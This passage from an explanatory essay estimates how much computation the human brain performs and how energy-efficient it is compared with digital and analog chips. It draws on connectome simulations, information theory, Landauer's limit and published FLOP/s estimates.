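This is about a tenth of the low end of Carlsmith's range. Modeling the chemicals' effects on synapses would take more computation. If ten chemicals changed the strength of each arriving spike, every spike would need ten more multiplications, which comes to 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s across the brain. Carlsmith's allowance of up to 100 FLOPs per spike covers these extra multiplications.

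Counting glia and gap junctions also leaves the total far below 10²¹ FLOP/s. If there are as many glia as neurons, and each takes 1,000 FLOPs to update ten times a second, glia add about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten gap junctions per neuron, at three FLOPs per millisecond each, add about 3 × 10¹⁵. These numbers are guesses, and the one for gap junctions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the errors would have to be much larger to bring the total near 10²¹.

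There is little evidence that glia contribute to performance at all. *Artificial Astrocytes Improve Neural Network Performance*, a 2011 simulation study, added simulated astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, to artificial networks. They improved accuracy, especially in networks with more layers. This hints that slow adjustments of this kind can be useful, but the networks were tiny by current standards and the study did not test what astrocytes do in a brain.

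### Emulating a worm and a fly

Researchers can test this more directly in small animals by building a model from a complete wiring map, leaving out most of the biology, and seeing what goes wrong.

Francesco Randi and colleagues, in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), found one reason why the wiring map had not been enough to simulate the worm *C. elegans*. They used light to activate single neurons in living worms and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring map. Some responses disappeared in worms with a mutation that interferes with neuropeptide release. Neuropeptides had been carrying signals between neurons with no direct connection, in some cases in less than a second.

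This counts against part of Carlsmith's case. He set neuropeptides aside largely because they are slow and diffuse, but in the worm some of them act quickly and have important effects. The worm is only about a millimetre long, so chemicals travel shorter distances than in a human brain. Even so, the finding makes it risky to assume that wiring carries nearly all of the brain's signals.

Extra chemical signals make little difference to the amount of computation, though. With 302 neurons, the worm has 302 × 301, or 90,902, possible one-way connections. If every one of them carried an extra chemical signal that took ten FLOPs per millisecond, the total would be about 9 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which a phone could still handle.

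More recent models have got further by fitting what the map leaves out. In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), Zhao and colleagues connected detailed models of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body. The simulated worm zigzagged towards food, as real worms do. The team had adjusted the connections to match recorded activity, so this success does not prove that each part of the model is right.

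A simulation of the fruit fly's brain gives better support for modeling neurons simply. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the adult fly's brain with more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses. They took the connections from a wiring map and estimated from images which neurotransmitter each cell uses. They left out the shapes of dendrites, gap junctions and neuropeptides. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted other neurons that respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. It also identified a small circuit for grooming the antennae.

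At five FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, a model of this size needs less than 10⁹ FLOP/s. Replacing every neuron with a network like the one from 2021 would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, millions of times as much. The model made useful predictions without that extra detail, at least for these behaviours.

Lappalainen and colleagues also used simple neurons in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting circuits, fixed the connections according to the wiring map and trained the unknown settings until the network could detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the team had not trained it on recordings of neurons.

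Feeding, grooming and motion detection are fairly direct responses to what the fly senses, and neither of these models learned from experience as a living fly does. Fly neurons also differ in shape from human pyramidal cells, so a simple model could work for the fly and fail for the cortex. To find out, researchers would need a mapped piece of cortex and recordings from the same cells, so that they could compare simple and detailed neuron models on the same task.

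## Analog signals in the brain and digital machines

The simulations of worms, flies and single cortical cells all ran on digital computers, which round every voltage to a limited number of digits. Olkowski claims that binary logic cannot reproduce the brain's chemistry, which could mean that the brain depends on detail lost in rounding. If so, no number of FLOP/s will match the brain, and every estimate so far is too low.

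A digital signal takes one of a limited set of distinct values, such as the 0 and 1 in a computer's circuits. An analog signal, as engineers usually use the word, can take any value within a range, like the height of the liquid in a thermometer. Neurons produce both kinds of signal.

### Spikes, voltages and concentrations

Spikes resemble digital signals in that a neuron either fires or does not, and textbooks treat all of a cell's spikes as identical. But the interval between two spikes can have any length, and unlike a computer's processor, the brain has no central clock that divides time into steps. If the receiving cell responds to exact intervals, a series of all-or-none spikes carries a continuous quantity. Panzeri, Ince and colleagues (2014), in *Reading spike timing without a clock*, note that the timing of sensory neurons' spikes holds substantial information about a stimulus, much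 of which is lost when researchers only count the spikes over a longer period. They add that it is unclear whether later stages of the brain can read this information.

A neuron's firing rate can also represent a quantity. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, uses the example of the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by echolocation. Cells in the moth's ear fire more often as a sound gets louder. The moth steers away from faint bat calls, but when the calls are loud it makes sudden, erratic movements or folds its wings.

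Other signals vary smoothly, including the voltages in dendrites and those passing through gap junctions. The light-sensitive cells of the retina pass on their signals without firing. Even spikes are less uniform than textbooks suggest. Maley's *Toward Analog Neural Computation* (2018) reviews experiments in which a cell whose voltage was already high before it fired had a larger effect on its neighbour. In some cells the spike also became wider, which increased the effect.

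Chemical concentrations, such as the calcium in a nerve ending or the dopamine around a group of cells, also change gradually, but they are only approximately continuous because molecules come in whole numbers.

### Digital, analog or neither

McCulloch and Pitts's account of neurons as logic devices described the brain as a digital machine. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* reports that the mathematician John von Neumann adopted their notation in a paper that circulated among the designers of early digital computers, and that Turing was using the notation by 1946. But Turing also knew of differential analyzers, machines that solved equations with continuously varying quantities, so he had no reason to think that a brain must be digital to compute.

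In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar concluded that neural computation is a kind of its own, neither digital nor analog. By their definitions, a digital computer works on strings of digits and an analog computer works on continuous signals. A train of spikes is not a string of digits, because its signal depends on the rate or timing of the spikes. The string 0110 stays the same however fast a machine reads it, but a neuron that fires at a different rate sends a different signal. A train of spikes is not a continuous signal either, because it consists of separate pulses.

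Maley thinks that the brain is probably an analog computer, but he defines "analog" differently. For him, a digital machine represents a number by its digits, and an analog machine represents it by an amount of something. A digital circuit stores the number 86 as 01010110 in eight parts, each at zero or five volts. An analog circuit can store it as 86 volts in one part. The amount does not have to vary continuously. An hourglass is analog because it measures time by the amount of fallen sand, even though sand comes in grains. In *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), Maley supports this definition with historical analog computers that worked in discrete steps. The moth's firing rate fits the definition well, because a higher rate represents a louder sound.

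The two positions are closer than they look. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini agreed with Maley's main conclusion, given Maley's definition of analog computation. Both reject the idea that spikes are the brain's version of bits, and the evidence on timing and rate supports them on this. But neither view implies that a digital machine cannot do what the brain does. Digital computers routinely calculate the movement of air and water, which are not digital either. The accuracy such a calculation can reach depends on how precisely the original signal holds its value.

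### Noise and finite precision

In theory, a voltage between 0 and 100 millivolts can have infinitely many values. In a cell, the voltage also fluctuates at random because ions move constantly and channels open and close unpredictably. If the fluctuations are about one millivolt, a receiving cell cannot reliably distinguish 40.1 millivolts from 40.2, and the range holds only about 100 usable steps. The number of usable steps is the signal's precision, which is usually given in bits. A hundred steps come to between six and seven bits, since 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128.

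Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1948 how much information a noisy signal can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the greatest number of bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the signal can contain, in hertz), and S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise. Power grows with the square of the voltage. If the signal's voltage is 100 times the noise, its power is therefore 10,000 times as great. With an assumed bandwidth of 500 hertz, enough for changes that take about a millisecond,

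C = 500 × log₂(10,001) ≈ 6,600 bits per second

This is the same as 1,000 measurements a second at about 6.6 bits each. The calculation assumes that the typical signal is 100 times the size of the typical noise. If the full voltage range is only 100 times the noise, the typical signal is smaller and the result is somewhat under 5,000 bits a second.

A digital copy of this voltage is accurate enough if its errors are small compared with the noise. If a computer records the voltage in seven-bit numbers, each step is 0.78 times the size of the noise, and rounding adds about 5 per cent to the noise power. With ten-bit numbers, rounding adds less than 0.1 per cent. Since the brain works despite its own noise, such a small addition should hardly affect it.

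Some of what neuroscientists call noise may be part of the signal that they cannot explain, which could raise the number of bits. But heat alone makes the voltage across a membrane fluctuate, and this limits the signal's precision. For a cell with an electrical capacitance of 100 picofarads at body temperature, the fluctuation is about 6.5 microvolts. Even if this were the only noise, a range of 100 millivolts would contain about 15,000 steps, or 14 bits. The 64-bit numbers used in ordinary scientific computing are far more precise.

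The same reasoning applies to chemical signals. If a small region contains 10,000 molecules on average and they come and go independently, the number typically varies by √10,000, or 100, which is 1 per cent. Spike times also have limited precision, and a digital machine needs only a shorter time step to reproduce even the owl's very fine timing.

Information also grows slowly with precision. If the voltage in the example were a million times the noise instead of a hundred times, the signal would carry about 20,000 bits per second, only three times as many. An analog signal would need infinite precision to carry infinite information.

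### Networks with infinitely precise weights

Some theorists have studied what a network could do if it had infinite precision. They compare such a network with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of rules and has an unlimited tape for memory. No Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

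In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied a network with a fixed number of units. At each step, every unit takes a weighted sum of the other units' values and the inputs. A total below 0 becomes 0, a total above 1 becomes 1, and anything in between stays as it is. If all the weights are ratios of whole numbers, the network has the same power as a Turing machine. If the weights can be any real numbers, even ones whose endless digits follow no rule, the network can, given enough time, answer any yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, including questions that no Turing machine can answer.

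The extra power comes from the digits of a weight. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof uses one weight to store the designs of infinitely many logic circuits, one for each possible length of input. The network, which has about 1,000 units, reads the digits until it reaches the right circuit and then runs it. If the circuits contain answers that no program could work out, the network can give those answers, but somebody or something must first have put them into the weight.

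The network is also limited in what it can do quickly. If its number of steps can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems in a class called P/poly. A Turing machine can solve these problems in a similar time if it receives a short string of advice for each input length. Some of that advice may be uncomputable, but Siegelmann and Sontag thought it unlikely that their networks could quickly solve the hardest search problems in computer science.

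The theorem assumes that the units hold their exact values from one step to the next. Any computation uses only some of the digits, but Siegelmann and Sontag showed that the number needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. If a network needed one extra bit per step, after 1,000 steps the signal would have to be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a 302-digit number) times the noise. A neuron whose range is 15,000 times its noise would run out of precision after 14 steps.

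Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledged that their work might not be relevant to human thought, because many people regard neurons as low-precision devices. They also suggested that this imprecision might lie only in what an observer can measure. Siegelmann's *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003) later presented such a network as a natural model of neural computing. But noise in a cell is more than a measurement problem, because it changes the voltage that the next cell receives.

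*On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, by Maass and Orponen, proves that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise in an analog network's values reduces the network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Such a machine can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, since it only needs to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. It cannot check for strings of every length whether a run of 0s is followed by an equally long run of 1s, because it would have to count without limit. The proof also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons. It assumes that the system works in discrete steps, its values stay within a bounded range, the noise is spread out smoothly, and the probability of a correct answer must exceed one half by some fixed margin.

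Some kinds of noise impose tighter limits. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag studied Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve and so has a tiny chance of moving a value a long way. They proved that a network with feedback and this kind of noise cannot even reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0. Each step erases at least a fixed share of the remaining difference between the two possible starting points. If that share is 1 per cent, at most 0.99ʳ of the original difference remains after r steps. After 69 steps, the difference is too small for the network to be right three times out of four.

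The theorems do not imply that brains are weak computers. A laptop is also a finite automaton, since its memory is finite, and it also has some noise. It can still remember the first digit of a string for years, because its parts push each voltage back towards 0 or 1 so firmly that errors are extremely rare. How long a brain can remember something depends on how much noise there is and how well the brain corrects for it, which the theorems do not establish. They do remove the reason for thinking that analog signals could take a brain beyond any possible digital computer. Anyone still arguing for this would need to find a quantity in the brain that noise does not affect.

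### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If the brain is chaotic, a digital copy that starts with a tiny rounding error will soon have a different pattern of spikes from the original, however good the model is.

The brain seems to be sensitive in this way. Mickey London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in a rat's cortex causes about 28 additional spikes in the cells it connects to. If differences in a brain's state grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20 milliseconds, a rate chosen only for illustration, a rounding error in the sixteenth digit would take about 0.74 seconds to become as large as the signal. Storing 32 digits would delay this by only another 0.74 seconds.

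But the brain itself has the same problem. If its noise is 1 per cent of the signal, then at that rate of growth two runs of the same brain from the same starting point would differ completely after about 0.09 seconds. The brain's skills, such as reading, survive this noise, so they cannot depend on one exact sequence of spikes. A digital model needs to produce spikes that the brain could have produced, just as a good climate model gives the right amount of rain for a typical April without predicting the weather on a given day.

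The objection is stronger against predicting what a particular person will do. Even a perfect model of your brain could choose differently from you tomorrow if the choice was close enough for noise to decide it.

A detailed copy of a brain could still be useful. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causes, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary did not mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would use the writer's actual memory or report that there was none. It would keep this advantage even if its spikes differed from the writer's from the first second onwards, provided that the memory itself was stable.

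### Quantum computation in neurons

The physicist Roger Penrose gave a different argument that digital machines will never match the brain. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding cannot come from following rules of that kind. He thought this understanding must depend on physics that no computer can reproduce, and he looked for that physics in an undiscovered theory linking quantum mechanics and gravity.

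Many logicians reject the first part of this argument. To see that Gödel's statement is true, a mathematician has to assume that the rules are consistent. If the rules were those of a human brain, which makes mistakes and is too complicated for anyone to check, no mathematician could know that they were consistent.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that the missing physics occurs in the brain's microtubules, thin protein tubes that give a cell its shape and help to move materials inside it. They suggested that the proteins can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines several arrangements at once, and that the end of this state plays a part in conscious thought. This requires the superposition to last for tens of milliseconds.

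The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that a quantum superposition in the brain would not last nearly long enough to play a part in thought. Quantum computers need extreme isolation, and many need temperatures close to absolute zero, because a collision with a single stray particle can destroy a superposition. The inside of a neuron is warm, wet and full of moving ions. Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the processes involved in thought take a thousandth to a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times as long.

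Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had calculated the wrong thing. Using what they considered the right distances and charges, they got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested that shielding by ordered water around the microtubules could extend this time. Their objection shows that the estimate depends on the details of the model, but even their corrected figure is at least ten times shorter than a spike. Their case therefore depends on the shielding, for which there was little evidence. In 2015, the physicist Matthew Fisher avoided part of the problem by proposing that the brain uses the spins of phosphorus nuclei, which interact much less with their surroundings. No experiment has yet shown that neurons use either mechanism to compute.

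Evidence of quantum computation in the brain would not by itself support Penrose's conclusion. A standard quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than a Turing machine, but it cannot solve any that a Turing machine cannot. If neurons were quantum computers of this kind, ordinary FLOP/s estimates of the brain's computing power might be far too low, but a digital machine could still do the same tasks in principle. Only Penrose's proposed new physics would make the brain's abilities uncomputable, and his conclusion requires both his argument from Gödel and his theory of gravity to be right.

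### When analog is cheaper

Digital machines can match analog signals because those signals are noisy, but this does not make them efficient at it. *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998), a paper on electronics and neurobiology, compares the efficiency of the two approaches. Analog circuits can use physics to do arithmetic. When two wires carrying currents join, the current in the combined wire is the sum, so addition takes no transistors. By Sarpeshkar's count, a digital circuit needs about 240 transistors to add two eight-bit numbers and about 3,000 to multiply them, while an analog circuit needs between four and eight for multiplication.

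Precision reverses the advantage. To get one more bit of precision from an analog signal, an engineer has to halve the noise relative to the signal. When the noise comes from heat, this takes about four times the power. A digital circuit gets one more bit by adding another wire and a few more transistors, so the cost of an addition only rises in proportion to the number of bits. Suppose that the two methods cost the same at eight bits, an assumption made only to show the pattern:

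| Precision | Analog cost | Digital cost | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1/256 | 1/2 | Analog, by a factor of 128 |
| 8 bits | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 12 bits | 256 | 1.5 | Digital, by a factor of about 170 |

The crossing point depends on the task and the technology. Digital circuits are also better suited to long calculations, because noise builds up from one analog stage to the next, while a digital circuit restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1.

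Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design mixes analog and digital processing, with many analog parts of modest precision working in parallel and the system cleaning up their signals at intervals. He thought the brain works this way. The dendrites combine voltages efficiently but with some noise, and the all-or-none spike then carries the result down the axon without fading. This explains why a neuron would use both kinds of signal, though other explanations are possible. For example, spikes are a good way to send a message along a thin, leaky fibre.

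If Sarpeshkar is right, people who compare the brain with a digital chip only in FLOP/s would underestimate the brain's efficiency, even if they estimated its capacity correctly. The chip may need thousands of transistors for a multiplication that a synapse performs through the flow of ions, with almost no extra resources.

### Analog and neuromorphic chips

Engineers have tried to get the same advantage from silicon. An analog AI chip can store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component (how easily current flows through it). The inputs are voltages, and the current through each component is its voltage times its conductance. These currents add up where the wires meet. For example, 0.2 volts across 5 microsiemens gives 1 microampere, and 0.1 volts across 30 microsiemens gives 3. The shared wire carries the total of 4 microamperes, so the chip has calculated an artificial neuron's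 weighted sum without fetching a weight from memory.

In 2023 researchers at IBM described a chip of this type with 35 million memory components. They used five chips to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights and came close to the accuracy of the ordinary software. The network took up more than 140 million components, about three for every weight, in part because a single component is not precise enough. The components also drift over time, and converting signals between analog and digital form can use up much of the energy the chip saves.

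Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain in other ways, and many of them are digital. As Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (2026), they bring memory and processing closer together and compute only when something happens. Similarly, each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes. An ordinary camera with a million pixels and 30 frames a second records 30 million values every second, even if nothing moves. If 1 per cent of the pixels changed between frames, an event camera would send about 300,000 signals a second.

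These devices are used mainly for specialised jobs. Operators have used event cameras in space to track debris, and the Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside graphics processors rather than replace them, because graphics processors are extremely good at the dense, repetitive arithmetic of deep learning. One of the largest neuromorphic systems, Intel's Hala Point of 2024, had about 1.15 billion artificial neurons, a little over 1 per cent of the number in a human brain, and used up to 2,600 watts.

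Digital designers have also adopted the brain's use of low precision. Nvidia's Rubin chips can use four-bit numbers, which is around the precision at which Sarpeshkar expected analog to be more efficient. Analog chips have still not replaced digital ones, which suggests that converters, drift and manufacturing differences greatly reduce analog's advantage in practice. Another reason may be that companies have invested much more in digital chips and their software.

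### What dies with the hardware

Hinton thinks that the manufacturing differences point to a trade-off between saving energy and being able to run the same program on every chip. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he introduced the term "mortal computation" for a system whose knowledge works only on the particular hardware that learned it. Computer engineers normally require every chip of the same model to behave identically, so that one program runs on all of them. This takes energy, because the circuits need voltages high enough to overcome their noise and individual differences. If engineers gave up that requirement, they could use cheap, low-power analog parts that all differed slightly, and let each device learn to work with its own.

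The price is that nobody can copy the result exactly. The artificial neuron described near the beginning, with inputs of 2, 1 and 3, weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and a bias of −0.1, has an output of 0.5. Suppose that someone copies its weights to a second analog device whose parts are each 10 per cent out, so that the weights become 0.45, −1.1 and 0.18. The output is then

0.9 − 1.1 + 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.24

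or less than half of what it should be. In a network with many layers, such errors can add up until the copied weights are useless. When the first device breaks, its knowledge is gone, unless it has already taught another device by example.

Hinton regards people as mortal computers in this sense. A surgeon's synapses are suited to the surgeon's own neurons and would not work in another person's brain, so a student has to learn the skill over years of watching and practising. Copies of a digital model can exchange their weight changes directly. The brain's reliance on its own particular neurons lets it run on little energy but makes its knowledge hard to share. People will underestimate digital machines if they look only at energy use, or the brain if they look only at how much a model knows.

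Learning is another difficulty for analog hardware, because backpropagation needs an accurate description of how the network turned its input into its output, which is not available if the device's exact behavior is unknown. Hinton proposed a method that uses two forward passes instead. Each layer adjusts its weights to respond more strongly to real data in one pass and less strongly to false data in the other. He reported that this method was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not work quite as well on several small test problems.

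The trade-off is probably less strict than the word "mortal" suggests. IBM's researchers trained their speech network on digital computers and transferred it to analog chips with little loss of accuracy, so an approximate copy can be good enough. Such copying works when engineers can set each component individually and prepare the network to tolerate small errors. It would be far harder with hardware like the brain, whose parts nobody can measure or adjust one by one.

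## Energy use and the physical limits

The brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure often cited by people who regard AI as a clumsy imitation of it. Psychiatric Times' *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (2026) compares this with the thousands of watts that large language models require and finds "a vast gap in efficiency". But efficiency is the amount of work done per joule (one watt is one joule per second), so low power use alone does not establish it. The machines that draw thousands of watts also answer many people at once.

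### Where the 20 watts go

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy, or closer to 50 per cent in infants. In an adult who uses about 100 watts at rest, the brain uses about 20 watts. Cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, but lose part of the energy as heat, so less than 20 watts is available for sending signals.

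Much of the brain's energy keeps its cells ready to signal. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a breakdown based on Lennie's figures: 28 per cent keeps neurons at their resting voltage, 10 per cent does the same for glia, 13 per cent is used for spikes, and about 1 per cent is used to release and recycle neurotransmitters and move calcium. Even a silent neuron has to pump ions, because its membrane leaks. Loose estimates collected by Carlsmith suggest that upkeep, such as making proteins and fats, may take about 40 per cent of the brain's energy. Because the brain uses so much energy at rest, hard thinking raises its consumption by only a few per cent.

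### Communication and computation

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy a neuron uses to combine signals from the energy it uses to send the result to other cells. An earlier version of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Together they account for less than a fifth of the brain's 20 watts.

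The split between computation and communication depends on how energy use is counted. The first draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at twice the later version's figure and the ratio of communication to computation at a little over 20. In both versions, sending messages uses far more energy than the processing behind them, so it is efficient for a neuron to gather a lot of information before it sends a spike. Levy and Calvert estimated in two ways how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire, and got 2,500 and 2,000.

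Total consumption is a better basis for comparing brains and chips, because both use a lot of energy to move information. The figure of 0.1 watts leaves out the energy the brain uses for communication, so dividing the brain's operations by it instead of by 20 watts makes the brain look 200 times as efficient. A fair comparison would have to leave out the chip's communication energy too, which is also very large. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, some 65,000 times as much.

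### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible starting states now lead to the same final state, so the cell no longer holds any trace of the difference. Physics does not allow that difference to vanish. It has to pass into the surroundings as heat, and the least heat per bit is

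E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erased bits per second

The limit estimate is the most bits the brain could erase if it used all its energy to erase them with perfect efficiency.

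Sandberg's figure is more than twice as high, at 1.6 × 10²² per second, because he took the limit at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The formula gives that value if the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) replaces the natural logarithm, so he probably made a slip of this kind. The error also affects his calculation that simulating every synapse with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about a seventeenth of the operations the limit allows, if each operation erased one bit. The correct fraction is about a seventh.

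Converting erased bits into FLOPs requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary operation on two eight-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces eight, so it erases at least eight. At that rate, 20 watts allows at most 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. Real multiplier circuits also erase bits in their intermediate steps. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, even an efficient design erases 512 bits per eight-bit multiplication, which reduces the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

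These conversions assume that the brain's operations are irreversible, meaning that nobody could work out the inputs from the output. For example, a sum of 8 could come from 5 and 3 or from 6 and 2. A computer that keeps the 5 along with the 8 can recover the 3, so it has erased nothing. In theory, any computation can use reversible steps like this, with some extra time and memory, and Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for those steps.

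Most of the experts who discussed the question with Carlsmith doubted that the brain gets around the limit this way. Reversible computing would also need hardware that wastes almost no energy, and neurons waste a lot. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, thought that some of the brain's processes might still be close to reversible. An ATP molecule releases about 36 times the energy that Landauer's limit requires for one bit. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, so on his assumption it does the work of less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

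The limit is a serious problem for the highest estimates of how much computation the brain itself does. If the brain performed Dettmers's 10²¹ operations per second as ordinary eight-bit arithmetic, it would need at least 24 watts, which is more than its entire power supply.

### How close the brain comes to the limit

Estimates of the brain's distance from Landauer's limit vary enormously, mainly because they count different things:

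- *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) credits the brain with 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and concludes that its computing and communication use only 1.26 times the minimum energy.
- *Information thermodynamics* (2024) puts the cost of sending one bit through a chemical synapse at about 10⁵ kT, or roughly 140,000 times the minimum.
- Levy and Calvert find that neural computation falls short of the ideal number of bits per joule by a factor of 10⁸.
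- Sandberg considers a simple model in which the brain loses about one bit per spike, which would leave it some 11 orders of magnitude from the limit.

The first result depends on the implausible assumption that the brain erases 128 bits in every operation, as if neurons worked with two 64-bit numbers. Noise limits a typical neural signal to far fewer bits. If each number had eight bits, the minimum power would fall from 2.37 watts to about 0.3, and the brain would use ten times the minimum instead of 1.26 times. The rate of operations used in the calculation is also an estimated maximum.

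The same measurement can support opposite conclusions. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates that the energy of one spike could power almost eight billion elementary logical operations, and treats this as a sign of how efficiently neurons pack in their processing. The physicist David Wolpert told Carlsmith that a spike uses very complicated machinery to pass on a single bit. If he is right, almost none of the spike's energy is used for computing.

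Wolpert's reading seems better supported, because nobody has found billions of logical operations behind each spike. People who think evolution has brought the brain close to the physical limits therefore probably overestimate its efficiency. But the limit is unrealistically low as a target, because fast, reliable erasure takes more energy than that in any machine. According to *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, the simple formula applies only to an erasure that takes unlimited time or is no more reliable than a coin toss.

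### Operations per joule

Chips are also far from the limit, so it is more useful to compare the brain with them. Dividing an estimate of the brain's operations per second by its power use of 20 watts gives its operations per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the power use of an Nvidia Rubin chip at roughly 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. At its peak of 5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second, the chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Sharma assumes 10¹² operations per joule for AI hardware in practice, to allow for cooling, idle time and the movement of data.

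| Brain's operations per second | Operations per joule | Compared with Rubin's peak | Compared with 10¹² per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | Chip 50 times better | Hardware 2 times better |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain 2 times better | Brain 50 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain 200 times better | Brain 5,000 times better |
| 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Brain 2,000 times better | Brain 50,000 times better |

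The first three rates span Carlsmith's range. At the low end, the chip is more efficient than the brain, even after the allowance for practical losses. At the middle figure, which he considers probably enough, the brain is only slightly more efficient than the chip at its peak. Sharma concludes that the brain is between about 1.5 and 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI hardware. That estimate starts from 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it leaves out the low-end case, in which the chip is more efficient.

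The choice of machine also matters. El Capitan, a supercomputer for scientific work with 64-bit numbers, performs 5.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. The brain is more efficient even at the lowest rate in the table, but no known task in the brain needs 64-bit precision, so this comparison overstates the brain's advantage.

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that engineers would take about 120 years to close the gap. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 25 nanojoules each, his average for the world's computers. That is more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. A good graphics processor of the time needed only about 0.04 nanojoules per operation, which reduces the total to 16 gigawatts. At Rubin's peak rate it would be 16 megawatts, though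 at lower precision. Sandberg wrote that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

### The exaflop on 20 watts

In the most popular version of the comparison, the brain performs an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, on 20 watts. IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power* attributes these figures to Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and dates his statement to 2023. The statement comes from the NIST blog post *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, which also compares the brain with a powerful supercomputer.

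Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, found an earlier, similar claim in a press release about the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen and added it to his collection of "brain lore". Boahen credited the brain with 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second on 10 watts, and thought a computer that powerful would need a gigawatt. Madhavan's rate is a hundred times higher. It matches Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating a network of spiking neurons and the median of the published estimates that AI Impacts had collected by 2015. The exaflop figure could have come from either, but neither is a measurement of the brain.

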